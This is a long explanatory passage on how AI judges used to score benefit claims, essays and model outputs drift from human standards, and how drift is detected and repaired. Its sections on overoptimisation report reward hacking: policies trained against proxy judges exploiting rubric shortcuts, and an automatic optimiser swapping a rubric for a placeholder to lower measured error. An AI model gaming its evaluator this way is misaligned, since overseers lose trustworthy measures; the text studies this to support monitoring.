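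Zhang and Yang separate these outcomes by what went wrong. If only the origin of the scale moves, every score goes up or down but the order stays the same, so a new threshold can repair the damage. If the order changes, no threshold can restore it. If the scale loses resolution, the scores no longer distinguish good cases from bad ones. Mistral's model lost resolution, but a manager would not have noticed from its comments. The model still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it separated flawed proposals from sound ones slightly better than its predecessor had.

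The researchers also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, in case the versions differed only in the information they had. This hardly narrowed the gap.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether updates to a judge that scores essays can change its severity without changing its agreement score. All five updates changed severity, and four also clearly changed agreement, two raising it and two lowering it. One update to Claude Sonnet raised quadratic weighted kappa by 0.03 to 0.06, and the next lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared neighbouring models in two families and found a reliable gain in accuracy in only two of 18 comparisons, both steps up from a very small model.

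The office can also change the assessor by editing the criteria in its instructions. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits which pass standard benchmark validation can still lower an LLM judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the cases it is meant for. For example, the office might add "check carefully for other residents" to the instructions, test the new wording on last year's claims and see no difference, because few of those claimants lived in shared houses. If it then extends the supplement to a district where many people do, the new wording could cause errors that the test didn't reveal.

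Changes in the cases and in the assessor can also offset each other, so that agreement barely moves. Suppose the newspaper's mistake has doubled the share of claims that deserve refusal to 20%, and the office starts using a new version of the assessor in the same month. The new version catches 70% of those claims instead of 40%, but wrongly refuses 4% of sound claims instead of 2.2%. Agreement is 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 96%, or 90.8%, close to the original 92%. But for every 10,000 claims, the office now wrongly refuses 320 people instead of 200.

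### The human standard changes

Some changes in the standard take effect on a set date. If parliament raises the income limit from 1 July, an assessor that still applies the old limit will refuse newly eligible people from that day. Changes that arise from deciding cases are harder to notice.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for LLM output. The task was to check a program that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants marked outputs good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks. Their criteria changed as they marked, which the researchers call criteria drift. People work out the criteria they need for grading by doing the grading.

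Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not expected, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants first required every item the program extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept those in which most items were. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so reference labels can reflect a standard that the labeller has already given up.

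The same could happen at the benefits office if its manual counted anyone who sleeps at the address as a resident. The caseworker refuses the first claim from someone with a live-in carer. After five such claims, the staff conclude that the carer is there because the claimant has nobody else, and they start approving these claims. The new kind of case has changed the staff's standard, but the assessor still follows the manual.

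Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, because their participants' criteria depended on the outputs they happened to see. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep reopening old questions. But the matter is uncertain, since their evidence comes from nine people in single sessions of about an hour, on a task that was new to most of them. Caseworkers with a twenty-year-old manual probably revise it less often than these participants revised their criteria.

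Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a Duke University study, looked for change over a longer period. They had 63 researchers rate ideas in their own field in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, a participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human idea from a published paper. The human idea was the same both times, but participants did not know it would be repeated. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

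People were not very consistent when they marked the same idea twice. The test-retest reliability of the overall mark was 0.59, where 1 means that everyone gives the same mark both times. An individual's mark had to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise.

On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher in the second wave, but the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.12; 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The data are compatible with both no change and a rise of a whole point, so they don't establish whether the researchers became more lenient or kept the same standard. With 63 participants and this much noise, the average had to move by about 0.57 points to reach significance. The main analysis removed no outliers, and different ways of removing them gave P values from 0.036 to 0.226. The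 study shows clearly that the ratings are noisy, but the word "drifts" in the paper's title is stronger than this result supports.

Noise and possible drift can also distort a claim of progress. After the first wave, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an LLM evaluator to the human ratings and had it choose the AI ideas for the second wave. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the rating of the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44. When the researchers subtracted each participant's own change on that idea, the apparent gain from alignment became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to +0.45.

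That interval still contains the original gain of 0.29, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from the alignment. The correction also rests on one repeated idea per person, and it assumes that someone who becomes more generous in scoring a published idea becomes equally more generous in scoring AI-generated ones. Still, the repeated idea, which works like an anchor set of one case, provides the only reason to doubt the gain.

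The relative weight participants gave the eight qualities did not change significantly. If that holds more widely, people may vary more in how generously they rate than in what they care about.

### Noise, drift and justified revision

A caseworker might refuse a claim on Monday that they would have approved on Thursday, even though their standard is the same on both days. This variation is noise, which scatters verdicts around a stable centre and averages out over enough of them. The standard has drifted when the centre itself moves.

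The office wants some of this drift. The change in how it treats live-in carers is a justified revision because the staff can give a reason based on the purpose of the supplement, and the people responsible for the rules accept it. By contrast, two years of headlines about fraud might make everyone in an office a little stricter, without anyone issuing an instruction or being able to say which claims now deserve a different answer or why.

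All three reduce agreement with an unchanged assessor, but they call for different responses. Noise is a reason to collect more verdicts and leave the assessor alone, while a justified revision is a reason to recalibrate it. After an unexplained shift, the office should examine its caseworkers before adjusting the assessor to match them.

The boundary between a revision and an unexplained shift is not always clear. The stricter caseworkers might reply that they have learned to recognise fraud. That could justify a revision, but it is a factual claim, and the office can check whether the extra cases they refused were fraudulent.

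### Something is optimised against the assessor

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It applies to an assessor because each score combines true quality with some error. Anyone who produces many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score selects for errors in the candidate's favour as well as for quality. The longer the search goes on, the more likely it is to find a candidate whose score is mostly error.

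Suppose the benefits office buys a program that condenses long files before the assessor reads them. To reduce referrals, engineers tune the program to maximise the assessor's confidence. Clear summaries raise that confidence, but so does leaving out a lodger whose status is uncertain. Referrals fall, and caseworkers no longer see the claims that most need human review. The assessor and the human standard have not changed, but the assessor now receives more summaries of the kind it misjudges.

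Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the proxy. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. Beyond a certain point it stalled or fell, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises and extends this work.

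Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The reason for the second term is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. No method that learns from them can expect to do better than pick the best of those, and the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

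Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain rises slowly as feedback is added. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million would allow at most 5.4σ, which is 38% more. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. A law of this form closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the gold standard was again a reward model, so the fit is weak evidence of how real people's preferences would behave.

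Overoptimisation also occurs with LLM judges that follow a written rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against lists of criteria. At intervals, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

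A constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises. But the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and no people scored the answers. The researchers attribute the divergence to shortcuts that satisfy the same criteria at every step, such as a tidy summary that counts as "well-organized" whatever it contains. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points, which supports this explanation.

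*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured the accuracy of a legal-reasoning model's answers before and after training against a proxy reward. On 320 test examples, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 points. The answers also became longer and looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations and legal jargon.

A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It ranks the answers exactly as the true standard does, so choosing the highest-scoring one cannot make things worse on average. The outcome depends on whether the assessor's errors are largest on the answers that optimisation favours. Earlier research summarised in the same paper found that true quality may also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and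 then recover. The benefits office's engineers could not tell which of these to expect without knowing which errors their assessor makes.

### Systems and people adapt to the assessor

Agreement can also fall when nobody is trying to maximise a particular assessor's score. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz describes a "co-adaptation spiral" among programs that search a collection of documents and write answers from what they find.

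Evaluators first compare an LLM judge with human assessors on the systems that exist at the time, and the judge does well. Developers then find that a similar judge is useful inside a search system, for instance to rank results better. Human assessors confirm that the systems improve, so more developers adopt the idea. After a while, the evaluators' judge is mostly scoring output that a similar judge has already selected. The original test was sound but did not cover such systems. A high score now partly reflects how closely a system's internal judge resembles the evaluators' judge, so worse systems may outscore better ones and spread.

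Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score whether or not it was any good.

In this account, D_t moves because many people separately make a sensible choice. That makes the spiral hard to prevent, because banning judges inside search systems would give up a real improvement. Dietz's article is a position paper without new experiments. It cites studies in which judges became unreliable when they scored systems built on similar judges, but it does not measure how far the spiral has gone.

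Claimants may adapt as well, though Dietz deals only with software. Suppose advice centres notice that claims go through faster with a tenancy agreement attached, and tell their clients to attach one. The assessor then has better information, and may agree with caseworkers more often. The centres may also notice that the phrase "I live alone" avoids a referral, and recommend it even to people whose partner stays four nights a week. The assessor would then classify those claims as simple, while a caseworker who asked a few questions would still find them doubtful.

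### People copy the machine

In all these cases agreement may fall, and an office that measures it regularly has some chance of noticing. The problem is harder to notice when agreement rises because the caseworkers have started to follow the machine.

In the office's sample of 1,000 claims, the machine and the caseworkers disagreed on 80. If caseworkers start seeing the machine's verdict before they decide, and accept it on half of those 80 claims, agreement rises from 92% to 96% even though the machine's verdicts haven't changed. Kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.69, just short of the 0.70 that the Educational Testing Service required of its essay-marking software.

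*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied 410 crowdworkers doing subjective labelling tasks, some of whom saw an LLM's suggested labels. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster. They adopted many of the suggestions, and their labels as a group came to resemble the LLM's. On some labels, the LLM's F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher when measured against these workers' answers than against those of people who saw no suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the LLM's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

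In an experiment like this, people may have copied the label without changing their own view. The office could test this by having caseworkers decide similar claims without seeing the machine's verdict. If the old disagreements return, the caseworkers' views had not changed.

If the disagreements do not return, the caseworkers' standard really has changed, and A_t, as defined, has risen. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the standard changed. The caseworkers may have noticed that the assessor averages seasonal workers' income over the whole year, checked the regulations and found that they require it. In that case the revision is justified, and the machine only prompted it. Or they may have come to suspect seasonal workers' claims only because they saw the assessor refuse so many of them.

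A_t could be 96% in both offices. This agreement is evidence of the assessor's accuracy only to the extent that caseworkers would have reached the same verdicts without the assessor. The longer caseworkers work beside it, the harder it becomes to find any who would have.

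## How loss of agreement is detected and repaired

When agreement falls, the office must find out whether the cases, the assessor or the human standard has changed. The usual tool is an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with frozen human labels that the assessor rescores at intervals.

The benefits office could choose 200 old claims, have caseworkers decide them without seeing a machine verdict, and store the answers. Together with a regular sample of new claims, this allows three checks:

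| Check | What stays fixed | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine scores the anchors again | The cases and their human labels | A changed assessor | A changed standard or new kinds of claim |
| People judge the anchors again | The cases | A changed human standard | A changed assessor or new kinds of claim |
| People and machine both judge fresh random claims | Nothing | The total loss of agreement | Its cause |

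If agreement on fresh claims has fallen but neither check on the anchors shows a change, the claims themselves have probably changed. However, the assessor may have changed only in how it treats kinds of claims that the anchor set doesn't include. For example, anchors chosen before the delivery company came to the city contain no couriers' earnings statements, so checking them can't reveal a change in how the assessor treats those statements.

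Rescoring anchors also exposes changes that cancel each other out. In the earlier example, agreement barely changed because a new version of the assessor arrived just as the share of unsound claims doubled. If the office had rescored its anchors, it would have found that the new version refused more of both the sound and the unsound claims.

The anchors don't need to match the normal mix of claims, because the office compares the machine assessor's verdicts only with the assessor's own earlier verdicts on the same cases. Half of the anchors can be claims that deserve refusal, although only 10% of ordinary claims do. Guo's repeated runs showed that an LLM judge doesn't always repeat its verdict, so the office should have the assessor score each anchor several times at the start.

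Having people judge the anchors again takes more staff time, five caseworker-days for 200 claims at twelve minutes each. The office should mix the anchors unmarked into the ordinary queue so that nobody treats them specially. Some verdicts will change just because people are inconsistent, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If 17 of 20 changed verdicts go from approval to refusal, the staff have almost certainly become stricter. If the changes mostly go towards the machine's verdicts, the staff may have started to copy the machine. The office can detect this copying only if it collected the frozen labels before caseworkers began to work with the machine. Someone still has to read the changed cases to decide whether the new standard is justified.

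### Why referred claims are not enough

Caseworkers already decide the 800 claims a day that the machine refers, but these are a biased sample of fresh claims because the machine refers those on which it has low confidence. Suppose its provisional verdict matches the caseworkers' on 60% of referred claims and would match on 94.8% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 94.8%, or 92%, but an office that looked only at referred claims would estimate it at 60%.

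The opposite mistake, in which the assessor confidently applies an outdated rule, is more dangerous because caseworkers don't see the new errors. Agreement on the claims it decides alone could fall from 94.8% to 85% while agreement on referred claims stays at 60%. Recalibrating the assessor on referred claims alone would also mean fitting it to 8% of its work without knowing the effect on the other 92%. Caseworkers therefore also have to audit a random sample of the claims the assessor decided alone.

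The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a scoring system that kept random checks separate from referrals. A program marked all 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading and language tests. People also marked about 28% of them without seeing the program's score, and the human score was final. The system sent people roughly 10% of all answers at random. It referred others because the program's confidence was in the lowest tenth or because the answer was unusual.

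The program met the agency's performance criteria for every question on the random sample but did badly on the low-confidence answers. The agency took this as a good sign because it meant the confidence rule was picking out answers that were hard for the program. If the agency had pooled the two groups, it would have underrated the program. During the test period, the agency also reprogrammed the scoring models using only answers from the random sample, with about 15% of those held back for testing. It then used the new models to rescore every answer. These results come from the agency itself, not an independent audit, but the benefits office could copy the design.

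### How large a random sample has to be

Suppose caseworkers audit 300 random claims a week. This takes 60 hours, or 7.5% of the twenty caseworkers' working time. At 92% agreement, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 300), about ±3 percentage points.

That is precise enough for overall agreement but not for the errors the office cares about. Only about 30 of the 300 claims are ones that people would refuse. The machine catches 40% of these, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30), or about ±18 points, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 22% to 58%.

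If the catch rate fell from 40% to 25%, the office would pay another 150 unsound claims in every 10,000. Overall agreement would fall by only 1.5 points, half the margin of error. By pooling four weeks of audits, the office could narrow the margin on the catch rate to about ±9 points and would probably notice the fall, but by then it would have made about 3,000 extra wrong payments. An anchor set with 100 claims that deserve refusal could reveal the fall sooner, but only if a change in the assessor caused it.

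The office can also audit some kinds of claim more heavily, such as approvals in which the machine was least confident. It then has to record how likely each claim was to be sampled and weight the results accordingly. Otherwise the audit would have the same bias as the referred claims.

### Testing continuously without constant false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If nothing changes all year, 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The office could test less often, but it would then find real changes later.

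*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a test that can run after every observation and still keep the total risk of a false alarm below a set limit. Li considers a company that uses an LLM judge to monitor its LLM product. When the scores fall, either the product (the "system") has become worse or the judge has become stricter. The benefits office has a similar problem when the machine's refusal rate rises from 6% to 8%, because either the claims or the assessor may have changed.

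The test begins with the anchor gap, which is the judge's score for an anchor minus the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At regular intervals, a program draws an anchor at random and has the current judge score it. The program rescales the gap to run from 0 to 1 as well:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2.

A value of 0.5 means exact agreement. The baseline q is the average of g over all anchors when monitoring starts. A judge that has always been generous has a baseline above 0.5, and the program doesn't treat this as drift.

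The program then bets on whether the judge has changed. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the next gap will be below the baseline, as it would tend to be if the judge had become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. It has to choose λ before it sees the new score, though it can learn from earlier ones. Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. If the judge scores an anchor 0.2 below the human label, g is 0.4 and the stake grows by 10%. If the judge scores the next one 0.1 above the label, g is 0.55 and the stake shrinks by 5%. A separate stake backs the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.

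As long as the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average out at the baseline, so the bet is fair and the stake doesn't tend to grow. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake of 1 in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In one of Li's experiments, the judge scored answers on five criteria. The program kept two stakes for each criterion, one per direction, and raised the alarm when any of the ten reached 100, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%. In the example above, 49 anchors in a row with a gap of 0.4 would raise the alarm.

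A second set of bets is used to detect a fall in the product's scores. An alarm from these bets doesn't prove that the product is worse, since a stricter judge would also lower the scores. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of further items, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm has gone off at any point before the window ends, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise, it is "system".

### What the sequential test detected

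Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and ran each experiment 60 times. One change was an unannounced switch of the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five items, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on a set of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 runs on a set of text summaries. The detection rate for the chatbot answers is 97% in another comparison in the paper, which seems to leave out alarms raised before the switch.

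On the chatbot answers, the test took a median of about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors, to detect the switch. Detection also depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the test found the switch in only 4 of 60 runs.

The rule never attributed the effect of the switch to the product, but this was a weak test. The new judge was more lenient, and the bets on the product could detect only lower scores, so they were unlikely to go off. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered the product's scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries. With a window of 50 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of the 120 runs on the chatbot answers. The longer window made the rule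 more accurate but delayed its result.

In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse, but Li still counted "judge" as correct because nobody can trust a changed judge's scores for the product anyway. An office that gets this verdict should therefore repair the assessor and then check the claims again, since the assessor may not be the only problem.

Li compared the betting method with a rolling z-test, which checks the average gap over recent anchors against the baseline. Repeating this test after each new observation at the 5% level, which Li describes as standard practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot-answer streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. The z-test detected real changes faster, but in 16 of 60 runs it had raised an alarm before the change happened. An older change-detection method, which Li calibrated to avoid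 false alarms, detected the switch to the new Gemini model in only 8% of runs.

The method's main weakness is that human labels go out of date. When the benefits office decides to approve people with live-in carers and updates the assessor to match, the assessor will start to disagree with the old labels on anchors for those cases. The test would correctly detect a change in the assessor, even though the change was intended. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time and setting a new baseline. The test can also miss a change that affects only one kind of case, because it averages over all the anchors.

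### The maintenance cycle at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan et al., 2026) describes how Netflix maintained an LLM judge while it was in use. Each week during the company's experiments, an LLM wrote hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. LLM judges checked each explanation against three mandatory criteria, each with its own rubric. If an explanation failed, the system sent the judge's reason back to the writing model as an instruction for the next draft. After three failed retries, the system dropped the explanation.

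Because the reason for a rejection shaped the next draft, Netflix measured agreement on reasons as well as verdicts. Human raters wrote down why they rejected an explanation, and another LLM compared their reason with the judge's. This LLM's comparisons matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. Netflix then calculated the share of human-rejected explanations that the judge also rejected for the same reason.

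The benefits office could use this measure too. A caseworker may refuse a claim because another person lives at the address, while the machine refuses it because it has misread the claimant's income. The verdicts match, but the claimant gets a letter with the wrong reason and may waste an appeal disputing it. If the income limit later rises, the machine will start to approve such claims while the caseworker continues to refuse them.

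Each week, Netflix drew about 300 explanations for human rating. The sample had fixed shares of explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped, and it overrepresented newer titles, where drift was most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Because of the extra weight on newer titles, the sample's agreement rate didn't represent agreement across all explanations, but the fixed design made the weekly rates comparable.

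The alarm threshold depended on how much the raters disagreed. Netflix scored the judge and each rater against the majority label and required the judge to be no more than two standard deviations below the average rater. Suppose three raters correctly reject 90%, 85% and 80% of bad explanations. Their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge has to reject at least 75%. If the raters instead reject 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the judge has to reject only 50%.

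Basing the threshold on how much the raters disagree avoids penalising the judge for a week of hard cases. But raters may also disagree because they were poorly trained, and then the threshold becomes lenient when it should not. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also very uncertain. On the other hand, each rater's vote counts towards the majority label, which gives people an advantage over the judge.

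Netflix planned to revise the rubric using the new ratings if the judge fell below the threshold on any measure. An LLM would propose a new version from cases where the judge had reached the wrong verdict or the right verdict for the wrong reason. People would have to approve the revised rubric before it went live, and Netflix would keep the old one in case it had to revert.

During the five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge's agreement stayed above the threshold every week, including on new titles, so the alarm never triggered any retuning. The test shows that Netflix could monitor a judge at this scale, but it provides no evidence about how well the automatic repair works in live use. Kong and colleagues say that they have tested the repair only offline.

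The weekly reviews were useful even without an alarm. Reviewers found explanations that met every criterion but were confusing. They also found comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Such cases don't necessarily lower agreement, because the raters and the judges may follow the same incomplete criteria. When a pattern recurred, experts revised the guidelines for the raters and retuned the judges to match.

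### Choosing and testing a repair

The right repair depends on what has changed. Zhang and Yang pointed out that after a model update, a new threshold is enough only if the new model ranks the cases in the same order as the old one. Otherwise the office needs to write new instructions or return to the old model. When the human standard has been justifiably revised, the office has to change the manual, the assessor's instructions and the labels of the affected anchors. When new kinds of claim arrive, the assessor may need examples of them.

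*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to restore agreement when the cases change. It divides maintenance into four decisions: when to recalibrate, which method to use, which labelled cases to give it, and how to change the judge's instructions. A separate component makes each decision, so an operator can change one component without rebuilding the others.

Their judges rated a chatbot's replies to online shoppers on bias, toxicity and personalisation, from 1 to 5. Each stream had 500 replies, and the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after reply 214. The system recalibrated the judge at six fixed points, four of them before the change. The table gives the median error, in rating points, for three methods with Gemma 4 as the judge on one type of stream:

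| Method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next recalibration | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Adding rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Choosing examples only | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The judge with the rewritten rubric was the most accurate before the change and by far the least accurate just after it, when its error was 11% higher than that of a judge that had kept its original instructions throughout. This was probably because the rubric had become too specialised in the earlier cases, though Kleinkop and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't prove this. By the end, all the methods they tested were again better than the original instructions, with both Gemma and a GPT model as the judge. Most had a smaller advantage than before the change, so the repair was only partial.

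The timing of recalibration also affected the error. In a smaller experiment with the GPT judge, the researchers recalibrated when the average error over the last 20 or 50 replies passed a limit. Compared with the fixed schedule, the most sensitive setting reduced the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric rewriting and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another method.

These results depend on ideal feedback. The system received the average of three human ratings for every reply, immediately after the judge scored it. The benefits office could get such feedback only by having caseworkers decide every claim, which would make the machine unnecessary.

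With a small random audit, a sensitive trigger would also react to noise. Suppose the office divides its 300 weekly audits into batches of 20 and recalibrates whenever a batch contains four or more disagreements. Even if agreement stayed at 92%, about 7% of batches would meet that threshold by chance, so the office would rewrite the assessor's instructions roughly once a week although nothing had changed.

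An office that runs an openly available model on its own computers can also train a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors placed in front of the text that the model reads. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested this method on similar chatbot replies in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. Training leaves the judge model unchanged and adjusts only the vectors, until the model's ratings resemble the human ones. Agreement improved in all 12 combinations of four models and three rated qualities. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because for each combination the researchers reported the better of two versions, chosen by its score on the test data.

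The method also needs many labels. The training set had 9,615 rated replies, and labelling the same number of benefit claims would take 240 caseworker-days. The office should therefore first try giving the model the full guidelines that its human raters use. In the same study, this alone raised one model's agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For bias and personalisation, the full guidelines helped only some models.

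### How automatic recalibration can make an assessor worse

Goodhart's law applies to recalibration too, because a program that tries many changes and keeps the one with the best measured result may choose one that exploits a fault in the measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this happening with a judge that rated software code from 1 to 5. The optimising program replaced the rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the testing software recorded a 3 for each missing rating. On average, 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the placeholder.

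The benefits office could make a similar mistake without any software fault. If drift had reduced the assessor's agreement to 89%, a program that maximised agreement would rank an assessor that approves every claim higher, because it scores 90%.

Wrong labels can also cause damage. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser deleted correct rules for checking legal compliance because they conflicted with a faulty reference label. A mismatch between the machine's assessment and a label is a reason to recheck the case, and sometimes the label needs correcting.

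Wahi concludes that an LLM should advise on changes but not have the final decision. Fixed checks come first, such as whether the rubric is still there and whether the output contains a rating. A change that fails any of these checks is rejected, even if an LLM favours it. The system then measures the result and restores the earlier instructions if performance has fallen. Wahi is one engineer reporting on his own systems, with test sets of between 9 and 100 cases, so his report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

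It would be sensible for the benefits office to test each proposed change on claims that weren't used to create it. The office should compare wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately, so that the assessor that approves everything can't score best. It should also keep the anchors out of recalibration, because if it tunes the assessor on them, good results on the anchors no longer indicate how the assessor treats other claims.

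### The Massachusetts essay error

In 2025, a routine human check failed to alert Massachusetts to an error in its school tests. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page by the state's education department (DESE), describes how the essays are scored. In grades 3 to 8, a computer gives each essay its first score, and people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, both a computer and a person score every essay.

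Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed the scoring error in mid-July, when some students' scores didn't fit their essays. An assistant superintendent of the city's schools looked at three of the essays. Two were off by one or two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 but in her view deserved a 6. The state traced the error to a technical fault that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and its contractor had them rescored. The department also said that one or two students were affected in each affected district, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

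If people read a random 10% of the essays, they would have seen about 140 of these 1,400. But 140 errors among 75,000 essays lower the rate of agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in an average. Anyone who looked at the largest individual differences would have easily noticed a 0 from the computer beside a 6 from a person. Neither source reports whether anyone did, or whether the fault arose only after the human check, in which case the sample couldn't have revealed it.

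The state found the error because it gives districts preliminary results and time to report problems. The teacher, who knew the students and had a reason to read their essays closely, had information that no monitoring program has. The benefits office could give claimants a similar opportunity by sending them the reasons for a refusal and a simple way to contest it.

Appeals can be a large source of such information, but they don't replace a random sample. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), Texas schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 written answers in its reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 a year earlier. People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one in five. A computer had originally given 58% of these scores, and people the other 42%.

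Human scores were overrepresented among the corrections, given that people mark only about a quarter of the answers. But the Texas system sends people the answers that are hardest for its program to score, and schools choose which scores to contest, so the overrepresentation doesn't show that people mark less accurately than the computer. An education official quoted by KSAT attributes the rise in requests to schools' greater awareness that they can ask for a review, and the rise doesn't show that scoring has become worse.

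Appeals also mainly reveal the errors that hurt the person who appeals. In every 10,000 claims, the benefits office would hear from some of the 200 people it wrongly refuses and from almost none of the 600 it wrongly pays.

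## Whether alignment can be permanent

Audits, anchor sets and recalibration take up the benefits office's staff time every week. The office could save most of that time if someone could build an assessor that was right once and for all. The argument that nobody can do this has three premises:

1. A fixed assessor captures the human criteria incompletely.
2. The cases and the criteria change.
3. Optimisation against the assessor finds whatever the criteria left out.

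The conclusion is that no fixed assessor stays aligned, so only a continuing process of correction can last. The evidence of drift supports the second premise for many assessors, but the conclusion covers every fixed assessor, including those whose criteria hardly change.

### Stable criteria and closed domains

A fixed assessor can stay right about some questions for decades. If the law sets the pension age at 67, a program that compares the claimant's date of birth with today's date will apply the rule correctly for as long as the law stands. The criterion is complete, because nothing else about the claimant affects the answer.

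Few of the office's questions are like this. Even the age check relies on a date that a person or program has read from a document, and a new identity card design could cause misreadings. "Lives alone" seemed simple too, until someone with a live-in carer made a claim. The office can still put the pension age and similar questions into ordinary code, which leaves less for the LLM judge to decide and for caseworkers to audit.

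The first two premises also don't show that a fixed assessor will go badly wrong. An incomplete rule may fail only on cases that almost never arise, and the law may stay the same for years. But nobody can be sure of this in advance, so the office has to keep checking even if it seldom finds anything to correct.

The third premise matters more because optimisation can make those rare cases common.

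### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI agent, which it calls a robot, that changes the world on a person's behalf. The person cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J < L of them in the robot's objective. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.

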